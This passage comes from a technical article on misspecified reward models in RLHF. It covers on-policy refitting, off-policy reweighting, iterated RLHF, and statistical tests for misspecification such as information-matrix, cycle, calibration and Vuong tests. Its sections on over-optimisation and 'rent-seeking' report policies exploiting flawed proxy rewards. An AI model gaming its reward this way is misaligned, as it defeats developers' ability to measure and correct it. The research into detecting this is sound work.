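Developers can respond by collecting new comparisons from the current policy and refitting the reward model. This changes the sampling weights and, in a misspecified family, the projection. If they do this in the length example at β = 0.2, where half the responses are long, 96% of the pairs with different lengths compare medium with long, and the best-fitting w drops from 0.78 to −3.35. The new reward model correctly ranks medium above long but wrongly ranks short above medium.

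Retraining from the original reference policy with β = 1 gives a policy that writes short responses 97% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.03, which is worse than no training. If the KL penalty instead measures distance from the current policy, the new policy writes 62% medium, 36% short and 2% long responses and earns a true reward of 0.56. The refitted model is accurate only around the policy that supplied its data, so the penalty has to keep the new policy close to that policy. Pooling equal amounts of old and new data gives w = −0.55, which still favors short responses, because a score of w times the length can never rank medium responses first.

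Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) reweight the original comparisons without collecting new labels in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They multiply the loss on each pair by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the original one. In the length example, each medium–long comparison would count about 50 times as much and each short–medium comparison a fiftieth as much. With enough data, this gives the same fit as fresh comparisons. But only 1% of the original pairs compare medium with long, so in a small dataset a few labels would determine the fit.

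Ackermann and colleagues also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy after each refit. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, their method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a gold reward model. Most of this improvement may come from moving the reference point of the penalty. In a separate comparison with one run per method, standard training scored 59.6%, and moving the reference point without refitting the reward model scored 67.5%. The full method scored 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. The reweighting in these experiments was very slight, because they raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014.

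In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) collected fresh comparisons over four rounds, labelled by a gold model. After one round, the gold reward became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergences. It did so even when they trained each reward model only on the newest comparisons, so the improvement did not depend on having more data. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but the gains flattened after about three rounds and some over-optimization remained.

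In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable choice, whereas Ackermann and colleagues did well by continuing from the latest policy. The strength of the penalty, β, may explain the difference. It was 0.0001 in Wolf and colleagues' experiments and 0.05 in most of Ackermann and colleagues', so Wolf and colleagues' policies could drift much further before each refit. Their runs that continued from a badly over-optimized policy often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

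Developers can also score some of the policy's responses with a better judge during training. In the rent-seeking experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward on a random 20% of responses and subtracted a penalty when the proxy had rated a response far too high. The final policy's win rate against the starting policy, as judged by separate language models, rose from 66.6% to 71.4%. Checking only 2% of responses, with penalties ten times as large, raised it to just 67.2%, probably in part because a few heavily penalized responses dominated each update.

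## How can misspecification be detected?

A low loss, even on new data, doesn't show that a model family is well-specified. In *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification*, Golden, Henley and colleagues (2016) simulated yes-or-no outcomes whose log-odds were a cubic function of one input, then fitted two models with four parameters each. One was the correct cubic, and the other replaced two of the cubic's terms with the square root of the input's absolute value and an irrelevant second input. Twice the total loss was 9,295.7 for the correct model and 9,295.9 for the wrong one, and their estimated losses on new data were also too close to tell the models apart.

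| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Information matrix test | Derivatives of the loss at an exact, unique minimum | Errors that leave the two matrices equal |
| Refitting with other weights | Several training runs | Errors that don't move the quantity compared |
| Cycle test | Responses compared in a loop, with many votes per pair | Any bias that acts like a bonus to a response's score |
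| Calibration on slices | Enough held-out examples in each slice | Errors that cancel within a slice |
| Vuong's test | Two models' losses on each example | That both models are badly wrong |

### The information matrix test

In a well-specified family, the curvature matrix J equals the score covariance V. White's test estimates both matrices at the fitted parameters and subtracts one from the other. With k parameters, the symmetric difference has k(k + 1)/2 distinct entries. If d is the list of these entries and Σ is the estimated covariance matrix of √n d, the statistic is

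W = n dᵀΣ⁻¹d

If the model is correct, W approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as d has entries, so a value far in the upper tail of that distribution is evidence of misspecification. For a normal family, the test reduces to checking the data's skewness and kurtosis. The two-peak data have a kurtosis of 1.38, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. With 1,000 observations and Σ computed from the fitted model, W is about 109, far above the 5% cutoff of 6.0.

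Golden and colleagues point out that equal matrices don't prove that a model is correct. Preference data provide an example. For a Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, V − J is the average over comparisons of

(y − p)(1 − 2p)zzᵀ

where y is 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise, p is the predicted probability of that, and z is the difference between the responses' features. In the earlier cycle of three 70% majorities, with all pairs compared equally often, the best fit predicts 50% everywhere, so 1 − 2p is zero and the two matrices are equal. The test cannot detect this cycle with any amount of data.

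The test is also hard to use on large networks. Even for a linear reward with 4,096 features, there are about 8.4 million distinct matrix entries to compare, and for a network with a billion parameters there are about 5 × 10¹⁷. The theory requires a unique minimum and invertible matrices, which networks generally lack. It also requires training to reach the minimum. Golden and colleagues accepted a fit in their simulations only if every component of the gradient was below 10⁻⁸, but developers usually stop training a network long before that.

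The full test can be unstable even in small models, so statisticians have developed versions that compare fewer numbers. One takes the logarithm of the average diagonal entry of J⁻¹V, which is zero if the model is correct. In simulations, such versions worked better than tests with more degrees of freedom. But entries above and below 1 can cancel in the average, and computing J⁻¹ is still impractical for a large network. Research continues on much smaller models. For example, *Detection of Cognitive Diagnostic Model Misspecification using New Lancaster-Chesher Information Matrix Tests* (2026) applies the approach to models that infer people's skills from test answers.

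### Refitting with different weights

Sampling weights change what a fit converges to only if the model family is misspecified. Developers can therefore fit a model under two sets of weights and check whether the results differ by more than noise. Buja, Berk and colleagues credit White with describing this test for linear regression in 1980 and extend it to other kinds of regression in *Models as Approximations II* (2016).

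Suppose judges compare three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, 400 times for each pair. The table shows the judges' choices and the predictions of three Bradley-Terry fits, which differ only in the weight on comparisons of A with B.

| | Judges' choices | Equal weights | A–B counted 4 times | A–B counted ¼ times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 52% | 57% | 42% |
| B beats C | 80% | 72% | 70% | 76% |
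| A beats C | 65% | 73% | 75% | 69% |
| Score of A minus score of B | 0.41 (log-odds) | 0.07 | 0.30 | −0.31 |

The last two fits rank A and B in opposite orders. Their score gaps differ by 0.61, with a standard error of about 0.10, so sampling noise is very unlikely to explain the difference. If A had beaten C 86% of the time instead of 65%, one set of scores would match all three rates, and every weighting would give a gap of about 0.41.

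Refitting can also show where a model goes wrong. Returning to their data on homelessness in Los Angeles, Buja and colleagues refit the model with extra weight on census tracts near a chosen value of one characteristic, and repeated this across the characteristic's range. The coefficient for the percentage of minority residents was negative at low values and positive at high ones, while the coefficient for industrial buildings barely changed. They are less interested in whether a model is misspecified, because they think nearly every model is to some degree.

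A result that is stable under one reweighting may still change under another. For a neural network, developers also need to measure how much the result changes when only the random seed changes, which requires more training runs. A network flexible enough to fit every training label may hardly change when developers reweight the training examples, because it can fit the same labels under any of the weightings.

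### Splitting preferences into scores and cycles

A cycle test checks whether log-odds sum to zero around every loop, as they must if scores are to fit them. In the small dataset, the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A are 0.41, 1.39 and −0.62, which sum to 1.17. With equal weights, the cyclic part of each is a third of this sum, or 0.39. Subtracting it leaves 0.01, 1.00 and −1.01, which sum to zero, so scores can represent them.

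In general, the representable part is the weighted least-squares fit of score differences to the log-odds, and the cyclic part is the remainder. Xing proves that when the log-odds are small, even the best scores leave a KL divergence of about one eighth of the cyclic part's average square. For the small dataset, this formula gives 0.019 nats per comparison, and the exact value is 0.016.

Xing applied the test to 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena on 64 language models. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the weighted sum of squared log-odds. Sampling noise also creates cycles, so Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model and simulated new votes from it 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them.

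The misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote, close to the 0.0038 that the one-eighth formula predicts. Much of that loss is noise, which alone would produce a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 43, compared with the 70.6 observed. Subtracting the noise leaves roughly 0.0013 bits per vote, which corresponds to a typical error of about two percentage points in predicted win rates near 50%.

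When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened (p = 0.06), and it disappeared when the analysis also included pairs with few votes. No single cycle stood out. The test gives each language model one score and pools votes across many prompts and voters. If one model is better at coding and another at writing, this pooling could create cycles even if scores fit the choices on every individual prompt. The study therefore rejects a single score per language model, but it doesn't directly test a reward model that scores each response to a prompt. Most alignment datasets contain too few cycles for such a test.

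### Calibration on slices of held-out data

If a reward model's probabilities are correct, its prediction errors average zero in any group of comparisons that developers choose without looking at the outcomes. Developers can check this by taking a slice of held-out data, such as all comparisons between a long and a short response, and comparing the predicted win rate with the actual one. *Maximum Likelihood Specification Testing and Conditional Moment Tests* (Newey, 1985) analyzes tests of this kind, which check whether an average that should be zero under the model is zero. *Diagnostic testing and evaluation of maximum likelihood models* (Tauchen, 1985) shows that the information matrix test belongs to the same family.

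Suppose we test the equal-weights fit on another 400 votes per pair, with the same win rates. It predicts that A beats B 52% of the time, but A wins 60%. This 8-point gap is more than three times the standard error of 2.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Other ways of grouping predictions hide the problem. Engineers often group them by confidence, which puts B over C and A over C together because both predictions are in the low 70s. The predictions average 72.5%, and so do the actual rates of 80% and 65%, so the group looks perfectly calibrated even though each prediction is off by about eight points. Grouping by response also hides the error, because a Bradley-Terry fit with free scores makes each response's predicted total wins equal its actual total.

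Slices are most useful for rare cases that later training might make common. In the earlier length example, the reward model predicts that a medium response beats a long one 31% of the time, while judges prefer the medium one 98% of the time. Checking the slice of medium-versus-long comparisons would reveal this error, but only 1% of comparisons fall in that slice, so developers would need about 10,000 held-out comparisons to get 100 from it. They also have to think of the right slice. If they instead test 100 slices at the 5% significance level, about five will fail by chance even if the model is correct.

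A misspecification test can be designed to check only the predicted mean and ignore the rest of the distribution. *Model Checking for Regressions Based on Weighted Residual Processes* (2026) develops such a test for regressions with many inputs. A world model that predicts a ball will end up in the middle, when it actually rolls left or right equally often, would pass because its predicted mean is correct.

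### Comparing two wrong models

Developers who already know that all their models are wrong may still want to know which is closest to the data. In *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses* (1989), Vuong tests whether two models have the same KL divergence from the data distribution. For each observation, let dᵢ be the log-likelihood under model A minus that under model B. The statistic is

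√n × (average of dᵢ)/(standard deviation of dᵢ)

If the models are equally close to the data and neither overlaps with the other, the test statistic is approximately standard normal. A value above 1.96 favors A at the 5% level, a value below −1.96 favors B, and a value in between favors neither. *Does Calibration Pick the Right Model?* (2026) uses the test to compare economic models that are all misspecified.

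The normal approximation fails if the two best fits are the same distribution, because every dᵢ is then close to zero. *Testing non-nested structural equation models* (2014) describes a preliminary test for this case. *A nondegenerate Vuong test and post selection confidence intervals for semi/nonparametric models* (Liao and Shi, 2020) presents a version of the Vuong test that needs no preliminary test and has the right error rate even when models overlap.

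Vuong's test can clearly favor the model that is worse for its purpose. In the earlier imitation example, Model 1 guessed randomly on rare prompts, and Model 2 sometimes began common answers with the wrong token. With 10,000 sequences, Vuong's statistic would be about 7.8 in favor of Model 2, although Model 2 gives a wrong answer 14 times as often as Model 1.

The test also can't reveal that both models are wrong, because two bad models can be equally far from the truth. *J- and MJ-Type Tests for Non-Nested Parametric Survival Models* (2026) notes this limitation and instead tests, for each model in turn, whether it generated the data. Shalizi's *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, a review of White's monograph, explains a related idea called encompassing. A true model should predict the parameters a rival would have when fitted to the same data. An analyst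 can check this by simulating data from the model being tested, fitting the rival to the simulated data, and comparing the result with the rival's fit to the real data.

### Why passing is not enough

A reward model can pass all these tests and still have the wrong target. As described earlier, Xing proves that judges' default tendencies can reconcile any true ranking with any votes. If ℓ is the log-odds of a choice, β the judges' attention and Δ the real difference in value, the default tendency needed for each pair is

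η = ℓ − βΔ

Suppose the true values of the responses in the small dataset are 2 for C, 1 for B and 0 for A, and judges pay full attention (β = 1). Defaults of 1.41 for A over B, 2.39 for B over C and 2.62 for A over C then give the observed rates of 60%, 80% and 65%. No test that uses only the choices can show whether this explanation is true.

If default tendencies were ruled out, the majority would have to choose the better option in each comparison, so A would be best and C worst. The data still wouldn't determine how far apart the values are. Values of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C would fit, and so would 100, 1 and 0 if judges paid very little attention whenever A was involved. These two sets of values would lead reinforcement learning to very different policies.

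Separating the explanations requires information beyond the choices themselves. In the tilted-bar experiment that Xing reanalyzed, the experimenters had set the angles, so each participant's sensitivity to the true differences could be estimated. It varied sixfold across participants. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, about the same as one step of true difference, though people may also look longer at a bar they have already decided to choose. Developers could get similar information about judges by planting known errors in some responses.

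### Modeling the cycles or fixing the target

A Bradley-Terry model that fails these tests can be extended with a term for cycles. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) models the log-odds for each pair as a difference in scores plus a cyclic term, and can also include known features of the pair. With 32 items there are 31 free score differences but 465 free cyclic parameters, so the model uses a prior that shrinks most of the cyclic parameters toward zero unless the data strongly support them.

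Okahara and colleagues' model gives the probability that the items can be ranked, which may be possible even if no scores fit, as in the small dataset. When the evidence doesn't support a full ranking, the method sorts items into blocks and ranks only the blocks. The researchers tested it on simulations and on records of animal dominance. It can't determine the log-odds of pairs that nobody compared, so its estimates for those pairs depend on the prior and any known features. It also doesn't supply the single score per response that standard reinforcement learning needs.

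A second option is to keep the scores but define them so that they don't depend on how often each pair was compared. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani et al., 2026) does this for rankings of language models. Its method first estimates the choice probabilities with any machine-learning method, then defines the scores as the least-squares fit to the log-odds, with every pair counted equally. For the small dataset, these scores put A 0.01 above B and B 1.00 above C, regardless of how the votes are distributed among the pairs. The ordinary fit with equal weights gives gaps of 0.07 and 0.93, because it matches probabilities instead of log-odds.

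Frauen and colleagues also correct for errors in the estimated probabilities, which gives valid confidence intervals even if Bradley-Terry is wrong. The method requires that every pair has some chance of being compared on each kind of prompt, and that, for a given prompt, whether a vote is recorded doesn't depend on its outcome. Developers can also get confidence intervals for a different target, such as the Borda count. Whichever target they choose still summarizes the judges' choices, so a habit of favoring bullet points would affect it too.
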